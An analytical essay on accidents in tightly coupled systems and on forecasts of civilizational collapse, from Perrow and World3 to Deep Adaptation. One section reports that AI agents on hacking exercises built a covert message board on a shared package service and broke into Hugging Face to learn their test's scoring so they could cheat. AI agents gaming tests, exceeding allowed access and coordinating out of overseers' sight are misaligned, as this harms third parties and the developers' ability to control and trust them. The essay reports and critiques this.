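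The CrowdStrike outage fell far short of a planetary catastrophe, and by 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99 percent of the company's Windows sensors were online again. Similarly, only isolated failures occurred in 2000 from the date errors that many people had feared would bring down computers around the world, and programmers had fixed most of those errors in advance. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought. His reassuring conclusion describes the world of 2000, before most companies moved their software to a few cloud providers.

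### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also connected in a way that OpenAI, their developer, had not intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did, based on six days of work at OpenAI. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to isolate them from one another. But they all obtained software packages through one internal service, and some found that they could leave messages there.

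Roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, so the agents looked for ways to cheat. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks have this flaw. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They believed that a grader would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

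Much of this fits Perrow's theory. Normally, an impossible exercise would just produce a failed agent, and a shared package service would just save effort. The two, combined with agents that could run for days, produced an attack on another company. Perrow lists shared connections of this kind among the features that make a system complex.

Perrow's failures, such as the stuck valve, combine by chance, whereas the agents searched for gaps and told each other what they found. If each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a particular gap, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70 percent. If the agents are isolated, only one or two are likely to get through, but if they can communicate, all 1,200 can use what one finds. Engineers often multiply the failure rates of several safeguards to show that they are very unlikely to all fail together, but that calculation means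 little when agents are working together to defeat them.

Virilio worried that attacks and accidents were becoming hard to tell apart. He was thinking of terrorists who used airliners as weapons, but the remark fits this incident better than most of his examples, because it was an attack on Hugging Face and an accident for OpenAI. It was not an integral accident, because the damage stayed within a few companies and the attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

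OpenAI had also had a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused the package service to fail. The company investigated, paused some evaluations, fixed a security hole and replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' earlier messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and within about a day the new agents were using the new copy to communicate.

The investigation fell well short of what follows an air crash. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI withheld nothing else important to their conclusions. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's repairs would work. They relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and those agents made mistakes. Shortly before the investigation began, METR had called for a fuller inquiry that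 would trace such behaviour to its causes in training and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted legislators to force AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. That seems reasonable, since aviation became safer partly because airlines could not choose what investigators looked at.

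### Whether to abandon AI

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow judged complex, tightly coupled systems by comparing how bad an accident could be with what it would cost to do without the technology. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricted shipping and genetic engineering, and kept but improved chemical plants and aircraft.

That comparison can change. In IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, Perrow, then 81, said he now thought nuclear plants could be made safer than he had believed, and that he had become more afraid of global warming. He had come to see the alternative to nuclear power as worse, though he had not found a mistake in his account of Three Mile Island.

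His method supports different conclusions for different uses of AI. It is a strong argument against letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because a mistake would be irreversible and people can make the decision themselves, but a very weak one against translation software. Many uses fall in between, and for those it is usually sensible to loosen the coupling, for example by using fewer agents, giving them separate services, or keeping staff who can do the work by hand. Removing the complexity is harder, because researchers still cannot fully explain what happens inside a large model.

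The best case for abandonment concerns systems more powerful than today's. People made flying safer by learning from crashes, which works only if they survive the crashes and can still change the design. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. If an AI system could do irreversible harm before anyone could stop it, and could also find connections that its developers thought they had cut, then neither learning nor redesign would be enough. Perrow's reasoning would then favour not building it. Nobody has shown that the next generation of models will be like that, but the agents of July 2026 already found connections that their developers thought they had cut.

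Perrow's less drastic remedies might have prevented the July attack. When OpenAI restarted its experiments, it could have given each agent its own copy of the package service or run a few hundred agents before running tens of thousands. Either step would have made the research slower or more expensive, and companies tend to connect their systems to save time and money.

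## Collapse as a prediction

Perrow and Virilio worried about accidents, which usually take minutes or days. Other critics expect industrial civilization to break down over years or decades, because it will run short of resources, poison its surroundings or become too expensive to maintain. Some versions of this forecast are now old enough to check.

### The Limits to Growth

In the early 1970s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model of the world for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and businesspeople. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues published the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The model, World3, links five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. It simulates the period from 1900 to 2100.

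Growth in World3 comes from two feedback loops. Children grow up and have children of their own, and factories make machinery for more factories. Farmland, minerals and the environment's capacity to absorb pollution limit this growth, but people may pass a limit before they notice it, which the modellers called overshoot. For example, pollution in World3 takes 20 years by default to do its harm. If emissions grow by 3 percent a year, they will be about 80 percent higher by the time today's emissions do harm.

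The best-known scenario, the standard run, continues historical trends. Industry uses up the easy deposits first and then needs a growing share of its capital for mining and drilling. Suppose it produces 100 units a year, of which 5 go to extraction, 70 to food, services and consumer goods, and 25 to new machinery. If 15 units of machinery wear out each year, industry grows. If extraction later takes 25 units and consumption stays at 70, only 5 are left to replace the 15 that wear out, so industry shrinks. Farms then lose the fertilizer and fuel that industry supplied, and eventually the death rate rises.

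In the standard run, welfare stops rising around 2020 and collapse begins around 2030. According to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), "collapse" here means that later generations are much worse off, not extinction.

Finding more resources delays depletion less than one might expect. A stock that would last S years at today's rate of use lasts ln(1 + rS)/r years if use grows at a rate r. At 3 percent growth, a 200-year supply therefore lasts 65 years, and doubling the supply extends that to 85 years.

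The economist Robert Solow objected in 1973 that World3 had no prices. When copper becomes scarce, it becomes more expensive, so companies recycle it or use aluminium instead. In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) repeats the modellers' answer that some of their other scenarios assumed much faster technical progress than in the past and still ended in decline. But World3 may make decline hard to avoid. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that the model's design leads every growth-based path, capitalist or socialist, to collapse. Physical growth certainly has to stop on a finite planet. It is harder to work out when it will stop and whether it will slow down smoothly, and World3's results on both depend on the delays and costs that its builders chose.

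### Checking the model against data

Herrington compared real-world data on ten variables, such as population, food and pollution, with four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3. For each variable, she counted the closest scenario only if its level and recent rate of change were within set margins of the data. If scenarios tied, she counted each of them.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome | Closest fits |
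|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (the standard run) | Historical trends continue | Resource shortage causes collapse | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Pollution causes collapse | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and very fast technical progress | Costly technology causes a moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilized world | The same technology, small families and a limit on industrial output | Population and welfare stabilize | 3 |

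These scores cannot show whether a collapse is coming, because the two scenarios that did best barely differ before 2020 and only one of them ends in collapse. Herrington acknowledges this, but she also calls the overall fit a testament to World3's accuracy, which is too generous. The modellers had last recalibrated World3 to data from 1990, so the comparison tests about 25 years of its projections rather than 50. Population and schooling change slowly, and extending the 1990 trends in straight lines might have worked as well, but Herrington did not test this.

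Her figures for rates of change are more revealing and count against the standard run. In that scenario, industrial output per person had almost stopped growing and welfare was already falling, while in reality both were rising. Food per person was falling in all four scenarios, but people were actually getting slightly more calories.

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) adjusted the World3 model to fit the data of the past 50 years. A program repeatedly varied 35 parameters and kept the changes that improved the fit. This reduced the total error by 18 percent compared with the standard run. In the refitted model, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

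There are good reasons to distrust that date. One fitted value puts 102 percent of working-age people in the labour force, and the error for human welfare doubled. The world's initial stock of resources largely determines whether depletion or pollution causes the collapse, but the program's estimate of that stock changed with the initial guess. This is to be expected, because Nebel and colleagues fitted it to data on fossil fuel use, which don't show how much is left underground. They warn that the timing of the peaks is unreliable and that the model is of little use for predicting what happens afterwards. They point to recent falls in the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, but the pandemic explains most of them, and by 2023 the index was above its 2019 level.

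Others have been less careful. Bardi (2025) had always said that models were not predictions, but wrote in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* that this might change as the future got closer. In *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, Warm (2026) used vehicle production to track industry and concluded that world population would start to fall in about 2030. About 130 million people are born each year and a little over 60 million die, so for this to happen, deaths would have to double, or births halve, within four years. By comparison, the Covid pandemic raised deaths by about a fifth in its worst year.

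### Tainter and the cost of complexity

The American archaeologist Joseph Tainter proposed a different mechanism in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He defined collapse as a rapid loss of complexity, in which a society loses many of its officials, specialists, social ranks and long-distance connections. Societies become complex to solve problems, for instance by appointing officials to manage irrigation or raising an army against raiders. All of this takes labour and energy, and since people tend to use the best solutions first, later ones usually achieve less for the same effort. If a new regiment consumes 4 units of grain and saves only 3 from raiders, taxpayers would be better off without it.

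Tainter's main case was the Western Roman Empire. At first, conquest paid for itself. After the Romans seized the treasury of Macedonia in 167 BC, they stopped collecting the direct tax on citizens. But they eventually ran out of rich neighbours within reach, and had to pay for the garrisons out of each year's harvest. Emperors paid for emergencies by putting less silver in the coins. The main silver coin was almost pure under Augustus, but less than 5 percent silver by about AD 270. Later emperors restored order with a larger army, a larger bureaucracy and heavier taxes. Some farmers abandoned their land, and many had little reason to defend the empire when invaders came.

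Tainter's theory of falling returns on complexity plausibly explains why the Roman Empire became weak. But the eastern half had similar institutions and lasted until 1453, so falling returns were evidently not enough to bring down a state. The east was richer and its capital was easier to defend. In the seventh century, after the Arabs took Syria and Egypt, it survived with a simpler economy and army. Tainter later used it as an example of a society that simplified without collapsing.

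Tainter's theory is also hard to use for forecasting because nobody can measure the total benefit of a society's complexity. Historians can say after a collapse that returns had fallen too far, but an observer at the time could not have known the limit. Tainter added that a large new source of energy can postpone the problem, as coal and oil did. He expected any modern collapse to be global, because other states would take over or support a single state that failed.

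### Collapsology

Pablo Servigne, a French agronomist with a doctorate in biology, and Raphaël Stevens combined many such arguments in their 2015 book *Comment tout peut s'effondrer* ("How everything can collapse"). They define collapsology as the cross-disciplinary study of the collapse of "thermo-industrial" civilization and of what might follow, and base it on reason, intuition and existing scientific work.

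*How Everything Can Collapse*, by Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, takes its definition of collapse from Yves Cochet, a former French environment minister. He considers a society collapsed when most people can no longer get necessities such as water, food, housing and energy at a reasonable cost from services regulated by law. This definition is better than most because someone could check whether a society meets it.

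Servigne and Stevens compare industrial society to a car that is running out of fuel and leaving the road with its steering jammed. The fuel is fossil energy, and the edge of the road is the climatic and ecological thresholds. The steering is jammed because society has committed itself to its present technology. Solving one problem can make another worse. A government that stopped oil use tomorrow to protect the climate would also stop the lorries that supply supermarkets.

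Energy connects many of these crises. If oil companies get 20 units of energy for each unit they use, they use 5 percent of their output to produce more. At 5 units they use 20 percent, and at 2 units they use half. Less energy would be left for everyone else, growth would stop, and borrowers who had counted on growth would default. Banks would then have less to lend for new energy projects.

The argument from declining net energy is strongest for a world that continues to depend on oil. A modern solar panel takes one or two years to produce the energy used to make it, and it lasts 25 years or more. Solar panels also cost about 90 percent less than in 2010. Storage and power lines use energy too, but a decline in net energy is easier to avoid than it seemed in 2015.

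Cuba shows that people can respond to a large energy shock before it becomes a collapse. When the Soviet Union fell, Cuba lost most of its subsidized oil, and its economy shrank by about a third. Buses stopped running, and adults lost around five kilograms on average. But the government rationed food, people rode bicycles and grew vegetables in the cities, and the state survived. A global crisis would be harder to survive, because Cuba could still import food from a world that was still working.

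The book sold well in France. Attac France, a group that campaigns against economic globalization, put early sales at 60,000 copies, and by 2021 they had passed 100,000. In a poll that the Fondation Jean-Jaurès published in 2020, 65 percent of French respondents agreed that civilization as they knew it would collapse in the coming years. The question didn't define "collapse", so many of them may have been expressing gloom rather than predicting a failure of basic services such as water. The movement had a magazine, which closed in November 2022. Igalens (2024) quotes its last editorial, which joked about collapsing before the end and blamed Covid for ruining the magazine's finances and making talk of collapse commonplace.

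An early review by Bonnet (2015), *Introduction à la collapsologie*, accepted that the world was on an unsustainable path. That claim is easy to defend, but an unsustainable path can also end in a slowdown or a change of policy rather than a collapse. Servigne and Stevens cite more than 400 references on the individual dangers, but the claim that these dangers will combine to bring down civilization relies much more on intuition.

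Revue Sesame (2021) warned in a critical reading of the book that acting on intuition could be counterproductive. Servigne and Stevens can reply that nobody will have conclusive proof of a collapse until it is too late to prepare, so people must use judgement. Doctors also use judgement when they suspect an illness before the tests come back, but they see many patients and learn from their mistakes, whereas nobody has seen an industrial civilization collapse. Intuition may be a good reason to investigate a danger or store some food, but it is a poor basis for saying that collapse is certain.

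Attac France objected on political grounds, arguing that because Servigne and Stevens refuse to discuss capitalism, they can offer only retreat or, at worst, a reactionary dead end. Thoreau and Zitouni (2018), in *Contre l'effondrement*, similarly complained that the story of collapse robs people of their collective futures. Servigne could answer that public ownership does not increase the amount of oil in the ground, and that his later book with Gauthier Chapelle, *L'Entraide* (2017), is about cooperation and mutual aid. He would be right about the oil, but Cochet's definition concerns whether most people can obtain necessities, which depends on distribution as well as supply, as Cuba's rationing illustrates.

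### Who gains when states collapse

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks who was better off after past collapses. He used a database of more than 440 societies from the past 5,000 years. He calls a society a Goliath if some people dominate the rest by controlling decisions, resources, violence and information. In his account, Goliaths tend to grow more unequal and fragile until a shock such as drought or invasion brings them down.

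Kemp argues that most people often benefited from a collapse because they no longer had to pay taxes, serve in armies or obey lords. One of his examples, recounted in The Tyee (2025), is the end of the palace states of the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC, when Greece lost its writing system, Linear B. Palace clerks had used this script mainly to record resources such as sheep, grain and labour. Few farmers could read it, and some may have been glad that their livestock was no longer recorded.

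*The People's History of Collapse*, a discussion of Kemp's book, points out that scholars usually rely on records left by the people who had the most to lose. This is a good reason to look at other evidence, such as skeletons, which suggest that people in parts of Europe grew taller after Rome fell. But skeletons can also mislead. If half the population dies and the rest inherit twice as much land, the survivors will eat better, as they did after the Black Death. Archaeologists find far fewer settlements in Greece after 1200 BC, and although some people moved away, many probably died. Kemp's claim that collapse was good for people is convincing for farmers who survived, but much less certain for most of the people who were alive when it began.

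Kemp expects a modern collapse to be harsher than earlier ones. Rulers trying to keep power now have nuclear weapons, and global warming is a larger shock than the regional climate changes that harmed earlier states. Ordinary people also depend much more on the system around them. Most subjects of the Roman Empire farmed, and many could feed themselves without the empire. Today only about a quarter of the world's workers farm, and synthetic fertilizer, made in factories mostly from natural gas, helps feed roughly half of humanity. If those factories stopped for several years, billions of people could starve, including many who never benefited much from industrial society.

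The city of Rome is a better guide to the modern case than the Roman countryside. The city had perhaps a million inhabitants at its height and relied on grain ships from Africa. By the middle of the sixth century, after the grain shipments had dwindled and armies had repeatedly besieged the city, only tens of thousands of people were left.

### The bet

Kirkpatrick Sale is one of the few people who have bet money on a date for the collapse of civilization. In 1995 Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, interviewed him about his book on the Luddites and asked when the collapse would come. Sale had never thought about it, and in CounterPunch's *2020* (2019) he recalls that he "blurted out" 2020 because it sounded far away and familiar, like the term for good eyesight. Kelly produced a cheque for $1,000, and Sale matched it. Their book editor, William Patrick, held the cheques and gave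 his ruling on 31 December 2020, and *Concluding our 25-year Bet* (Kelly, 2021) reproduces it.

| Condition | What Sale described in 1995 | Patrick's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Economic collapse | A worthless dollar, yen and mark, and a crisis far worse than the Depression | Kelly won easily |
| War between rich and poor | The poorest fifth rebels, and poor nations rise up against rich ones | A toss-up, with a slight edge to Sale |
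| Environmental disaster | Australia and most of Africa become unlivable | Sale won |

Patrick awarded the bet to Kelly because Sale needed all three disasters to happen together, but he called the result a "squeaker". It was close only because of Kelly's wording. Kelly had bet that the world would be "not even close" to the disaster Sale described, so Patrick asked whether each condition was close to coming true. He decided that the environmental one was, because of fires, floods and melting ice. Judged by what Sale had actually described, all three predictions failed. Australia's population had grown from 18 million to nearly 26 million, and the treaty against chlorofluorocarbons had allowed the ozone layer to begin recovering. Sale at first refused to accept the ruling, but agreed to pay a year later.

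The outcome of Sale's bet is strong evidence against the view that collapse was almost certain to come soon, but it hardly affects the view that there is a small risk every year. Someone in 1995 might have thought Sale's theory and the view that collapse will never happen were equally likely. If Sale's theory gave a 90 percent chance of collapse by 2020, that person should have given it only a 9 percent chance of being right by the end of that year. A more cautious theory, with a 1 percent chance of collapse each year, gave a 78 percent chance of no collapse over the 25 years. If the person had started with the same even odds between this theory and no collapse ever, they should still have given it a 44 percent chance.

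The outcome of Sale's bet with Kelly is weak evidence against a slow decline. In Ecosophia's *The Last Years of Progress*, John Michael Greer argues that Sale's mistake was to expect a sudden crash. Greer points out that even in the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, industrial output in 2050 is still higher than in 1950. He adds that Sale should have asked Kelly to bet on the arrival of fusion power and space colonies. This is a fair complaint, since optimists also make bad predictions but seldom have to bet on them.

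But a prediction of slow decline needs a test too. If every bad year counts as decline and every good year as a temporary exception, no evidence could count against it. Greer does not offer a good test. He writes that infant mortality in the United States is comparable to Indonesia's, although Indonesia's is about three times as high. He also says that events have followed the standard run fairly exactly, but Herrington's data show industrial output and welfare rising when that scenario had them flat or falling.

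Kelly offered Sale a second bet, for $2,000, that the world would be nowhere near collapse in 2045. Sale declined. In the refitted World3 model, industrial output is already at its peak and collapse begins by 2030. That prediction can be tested sooner, and checking it should be fairly easy because governments publish industrial output figures every month. Nebel and colleagues warned readers, however, not to rely on the date.

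## Accepting decline: Dark Mountain and Deep Adaptation

Some people who expect industrial civilization to decline try harder to prevent it, and a few want to hasten it. Others accept the decline, which means they think it is too late to prevent it and ask how to live through it. Accepting decline is different from predicting it or wanting it, just as a patient can accept a terminal diagnosis without wanting to die. But a patient's attitude usually has little effect on the disease, whereas a society's decline depends partly on whether its members try to stop it. Most arguments about acceptance concern this difference.

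### Uncivilisation

In 2007 the English environmental journalist Paul Kingsnorth announced on his blog that he was giving up journalism and had an idea for a new publication. Dougald Hine read the post, and the two began meeting in pubs, as Hine recalls in *Uncivilisation*. Two years later they published a twenty-page pamphlet and founded the Dark Mountain Project, a movement of writers and artists with its own journal.

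In *The Dark Mountain Manifesto*, Kingsnorth and Hine (2009) argue that civilization rests on three myths: that history is progress, that humans are at the centre of things, and that humans are separate from nature. They consider these myths especially dangerous because people have forgotten that they are myths. In their view, environmentalism failed because it came to share these myths. It set out to protect wild places but ended up promising that people could live much as before, with wind turbines instead of coal.

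Kingsnorth and Hine refuse to treat the crisis as a set of problems with technical or political solutions. They want writers to tell stories in which people are not the point of the planet. Common Dreams (2009) observed in a review of the pamphlet that they seemed to want a change of sensibility rather than new policies. They end the pamphlet with the promise that the end of the world as people know it is not the end of everything. Hine placed those lines at the start of *The Dark Mountain Project* (2018), his report on how readers had received the pamphlet.

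Stories probably do not explain so much, since countries with very different myths industrialized in similar ways. A different story could still matter if it made people willing to accept the disadvantages of refusing a technology, as Amish beliefs do.

### The exchange with Monbiot

In August 2009 the Guardian published six letters between Kingsnorth and its environmental columnist George Monbiot, under the title *Should We Seek to Save Industrial Civilisation?* (Monbiot and Kingsnorth, 2009). Kingsnorth's argument runs roughly as follows:

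1. Population, carbon dioxide, water use, extinctions and economic output have all risen steeply since about 1950, and one economy drives them all.
2. That economy depends on growth, so nobody can tame it without causing it to collapse.
3. A crash is therefore coming, and it is too late to stop it.
4. False hope is worse than no hope.
5. So people should stop trying to save industrial civilization and learn to live through its fall.

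Monbiot shared much of this gloom. But he thought a crash would kill billions, because without fossil fuels, or an equivalent investment in other energy, the world could support two billion people at most. He expected violent men to rule the survivors, who would start wrecking the planet again as soon as they recovered. He wrote that the chance of preventing all this was small, but that it would be zero if people gave up.

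Kingsnorth's third step is the weakest. A graph that rises until 2000 does not show what happens next, and some of the trends he cites have since slowed or levelled off. World population growth has fallen from about 2 percent a year in the late 1960s to under 1 percent, and the catch of wild fish has been roughly flat since the 1990s. Efforts at prevention have also had some effect. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected about 2.8 degrees of warming by 2100 under current policies, down from 3 to 3.5 degrees ten years earlier. That much warming would still be dangerous, but the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing anyone does makes a difference.

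Monbiot asked twice how many people would survive, and Kingsnorth never gave a number. Kingsnorth had a possible answer in the "long descent" he expected instead of a sudden crash, but it depends on how long the descent would take, which he did not say. For the 6.8 billion people of 2009 to become two billion over 150 years, the population would have to shrink by about 0.8 percent a year. The number of Japanese citizens is already falling almost that fast because of low birth rates, not famine. Over 50 years, the rate would have to be about 2.4 percent. The world would not shrink that quickly even if nobody had any more children, so a 50-year descent would mean early death on a huge scale.

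Kingsnorth denied Monbiot's charge that he yearned for the apocalypse. But he went beyond accepting decline when he wrote that he was sure some good would come of it, because the present culture was a "weapon of planetary mass destruction".

Kingsnorth had a stronger argument about honesty. Monbiot admitted that he had been "almost professionally optimistic" for years because he thought that saying there was no hope would make it true. Readers are entitled to know when a campaigner sounds more hopeful than he is. But Kingsnorth claimed a certainty he did not have, and it would have been just as honest to say that the chance was small but worth taking.

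Trying to prevent a crash can be worthwhile even with little hope of success. If a crash would kill five billion people, a campaign that lowered its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would save five million lives on average. Kingsnorth could have replied that preparation saves lives too. If a crash were 90 percent likely and preparation saved 1 percent of those who would otherwise die in it, the expected gain would be 45 million lives. These numbers are invented, and different ones would favour prevention. The two men argued mostly about hope and fear, but the useful question was how much prevention and preparation could each achieve.

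John Michael Greer, from whom Kingsnorth had taken the phrase "long descent", thought both men were too optimistic. Global Dashboard quotes him complaining that each promised a future better than the present. Monbiot later moved some way towards Kingsnorth. In a passage reproduced in the University of Bath's *George Monbiot on despair, hope and action*, he wrote that the world had evidently missed its chance to stay below two degrees of warming. He still wanted people to act, first of all to spread the losses over as long as possible, so that children and grandchildren could know something of the natural world. This is close to the "managed retreat" Kingsnorth had proposed, except that Monbiot expected it to take political work.

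### The founders' later books

In *At Work in the Ruins* (2023), Hine explains why he decided to stop talking about climate change. Science can measure the warming, he argues, but it cannot settle whether the trouble is bad luck with atmospheric chemistry or the result of a way of treating the world. During the Covid pandemic he saw politicians use "the science" to shut down arguments that were really about values. He feared the same would happen with climate policy, leading to large-scale technical management, and he preferred many small local efforts. He suggests salvaging what is good from the present way of life, mourning what people cannot take with them, and taking up again what earlier generations abandoned.

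He is right that measurements cannot determine how much risk people should accept. But if everyone who distrusts technical management stops talking about the climate, the managers will make that decision without them.

Kingsnorth joined the Romanian Orthodox Church in 2021. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he uses "the Machine" to mean a combination of technology, money and state power that uproots people from their past, their places and their religion. He draws on Mumford and Ellul, but his explanation is increasingly spiritual. He asks whether the engineers who build AI are making a tool or summoning something, and he means Ahriman, a spirit of cold materialism he borrows from the mystic Rudolf Steiner, as more than a metaphor.

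Many of the book's warmest readers were religious conservatives. On the left, MR Online's *On Paul Kingsnorth and Unruly Nature* treats his earlier essays as a Romantic challenge that socialists should take seriously. A reader who does not share his faith can explain the race to build AI by competition alone. The spiritual account also has a practical drawback, because governments have no way to inspect a demon as they would a company.

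He recommends a kind of technological asceticism, in which some people set strict limits on their devices and others give them up altogether. This advice does not depend on the demon. The Amish do something similar, but they have a church district to share the difficulties. Someone who gives up a smartphone alone may find that the bank, the car park and the child's school are all set up for people who have one.

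### Deep Adaptation

Hine was also among the people who encouraged Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, to review the latest climate research. Reviewers for a management journal asked for major changes to the resulting paper, and one did not want him to dishearten readers. Bendell refused and released it through his own institute. Bendell (2018), in *Deep Adaptation*, which he revised in 2020, reasons in four steps:

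1. Arctic ice, sea level and methane are changing in a "non-linear" way, which means out of proportion to the emissions that people add.
2. Such changes feed on themselves and are probably unstoppable.
3. Cutting emissions and removing carbon from the air will therefore come too late to prevent severe damage to farming within about twenty years.
4. So societies will collapse in the near term.

He defines collapse as "an uneven ending of our normal modes of sustenance, shelter, security, pleasure ...". This is much vaguer than the collapsologists' definition, which someone could check.

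Bendell does not argue for the fourth step, from bad harvests to the collapse of a society. The original abstract of *Deep adaptation* referred to "an inevitable near term social collapse". In the revised version, he wrote that he believes collapse to be inevitable, and added that the paper does not prove it. He says he based this conclusion on social, economic and political factors that he had not yet published. Cuba's experience in the 1990s shows that bad harvests need not end a society.

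He then offers four questions for people who share his expectation: what they most want to keep (resilience); what they should let go of so as not to make matters worse, such as houses on a vulnerable coast (relinquishment); what older ways they could bring back (restoration); and with whom they should make peace (reconciliation). Joy used "relinquishment" to mean not developing a technology in the first place. The questions are sensible even for someone who thinks collapse unlikely, since a town that may flood has to decide what to defend in either case.

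### The rebuttal

The paper reached far beyond its intended audience of management scholars. By the end of 2020, people had downloaded it more than a million times, according to *Facts on Deep Adaptation* (Bendell, 2020). It was influential in the protest movement Extinction Rebellion. Three of the movement's members, Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt, wrote the most detailed criticism, *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (2020). Bendell answered them almost line by line.

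| Subject | Nicholas and colleagues | Bendell's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic sea ice | Ice-free summers would add about 0.15–0.2°C, and about half of that has already happened | Admits that his higher figure applies only to a year-round loss of ice |
| Methane | The Arctic emits 2–10 million tons a year, and fossil fuels about 100 million | Says he never claimed that a huge release had begun, only that nobody could rule one out |
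| Non-linear change | "Non-linear" does not mean "unstoppable": epidemics grow that way, and people contain them | Calls this reasonable but irrelevant to processes as massive as melting ice |
| Tipping points | A chain of them might take centuries or millennia | Cites a 2019 article suggesting that it may already have begun |
| How societies would collapse | He gives no mechanism | Agrees, and recommends Servigne and Stevens |

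Nicholas and colleagues have the stronger case on most of the physical science, and some of Bendell's other figures are wrong too. He writes that September sea ice has shrunk by 13.2 percent a decade since 1980, "so that over two thirds of the ice cover has gone". At that rate, between 40 and 50 percent would have gone by 2018. He reports that nine tipping points show signs of being active, then two sentences later calls them "already active". In the revised paper, he cites a study for a 20 percent chance of human extinction this century, but in his reply to the critics he cites the same study for a chance of 1 in 20, which is 5 percent.

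The critics also made mistakes. They treated a scenario in which hundreds of nuclear reactors melt down as one that Bendell took seriously, but he was describing other people's beliefs. They also claimed that if all 450 reactors released as much radiation as Chernobyl, the average dose per square mile would be far lower than Ukraine's in 1986. The Earth's surface is about 845 times the size of Ukraine, so each Ukraine-sized area would receive roughly half of Chernobyl's release. Ukraine received only part of that release, because much of it fell on Belarus and Russia, so the doses could be similar. The critics' conclusion still holds, since nearly everyone in Ukraine survived.

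Bendell's warnings about temperature have so far proved more accurate than his forecast of collapse. He cited a warning that the chance of passing 1.5 degrees by 2025 was at least 10 percent, and 2024 was about 1.55 degrees warmer than pre-industrial times, although governments use a long-term average, not a single year. In the 2020 version of his paper, he expected disruptions to the basic functioning of societies, including rich ones, in less than ten years. The Arctic still had ice in September 2025, and the world's grain harvest that year was the largest ever.

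Nicholas and colleagues also objected that Bendell had ignored justice. The original paper never uses the word, and they thought that adapting at home while poorer countries suffered first amounted to lifeboat ethics. Bendell replied that he had written for Western managers and had dealt with justice elsewhere. In openDemocracy's *To criticise Deep Adaptation, start here*, he conceded that the people drawn to the discussion tend to be middle class and that some of its emphasis on grief and love might seem self-soothing. This repeats Monbiot's complaint, which is stronger here because Bendell was writing for people who could afford to move.

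In 2020, a scholar of religion at the University of Vermont called Deep Adaptation a spiritual movement and warned that both sides could overlook this when arguing over data. Its spiritual character may explain why people stayed after reading the criticism. But some had changed their life plans because of the forecast, and they needed to know whether it was sound.

### Whether doom messages stop people from acting

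Nicholas and colleagues cited a survey of 50,000 people in which those who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to act or to support climate policies. The survey cannot show whether the belief or the inaction came first, since people who do not want to act have a motive to believe that it is too late. Bendell pointed to activists who expected collapse and went to jail anyway. He also cited a 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, which found that frightening messages do change behaviour on average. But most of those messages were about health, where people can often still avoid the danger, and they worked better when they told people how to do so.

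Experiments are better evidence. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One message, a set of alarming facts in a "doom and gloom" style, raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1 percent, more than any of the others. To measure action, the researchers let participants earn real trees by searching through numbers for particular combinations, a dull task that *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* describes in more detail. None of the 11 increased this work, and the gloomy facts reduced it. Gloomy messages therefore apparently encourage people to share information but discourage them from acting, at least for the next few minutes.

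*Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* reports a similar result for a climate game in which players chose their own path but every path ended badly. Playing it lowered support for climate policies and reduced action. The researchers suspected hopelessness but did not test for it, and they could not tell whether the bad endings caused the effect because no version of the game ended well.

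The newest experiment is weaker evidence against doom than O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) suggest. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, they showed 521 British adults a simulated social media feed with four doom headlines, four ordinary climate headlines and four unrelated ones. About half had first watched a video warning them about emotional manipulation. For each extra point of manipulation that participants perceived in the doom headlines, their intention to act for the environment was 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale. O'Boyle and colleagues conclude that communicators should reconsider doom messages.

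But everyone saw the doom headlines, so the experiment had no comparison group that hadn't seen them. The warning video allows a partial check, because it raised the headlines' manipulation rating from 4.40 to 5.34 out of 7. If feeling manipulated made people less willing to act, the video should have lowered their intentions by about 0.12 points. Instead, intentions were practically the same, at 3.32 in the group that saw the video and 3.28 in the other. More likely, people who already cared less about the climate were quicker to call the headlines manipulative.

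People may also gain hope by acting, rather than needing it first. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (2026) followed young activists and volunteers, who were more distressed about the climate than other young people at the start. After six months, taking action was associated with more hope and better wellbeing, although their distress about the climate had also risen. The young people chose whether to take part, so the study cannot prove that action caused the hope.

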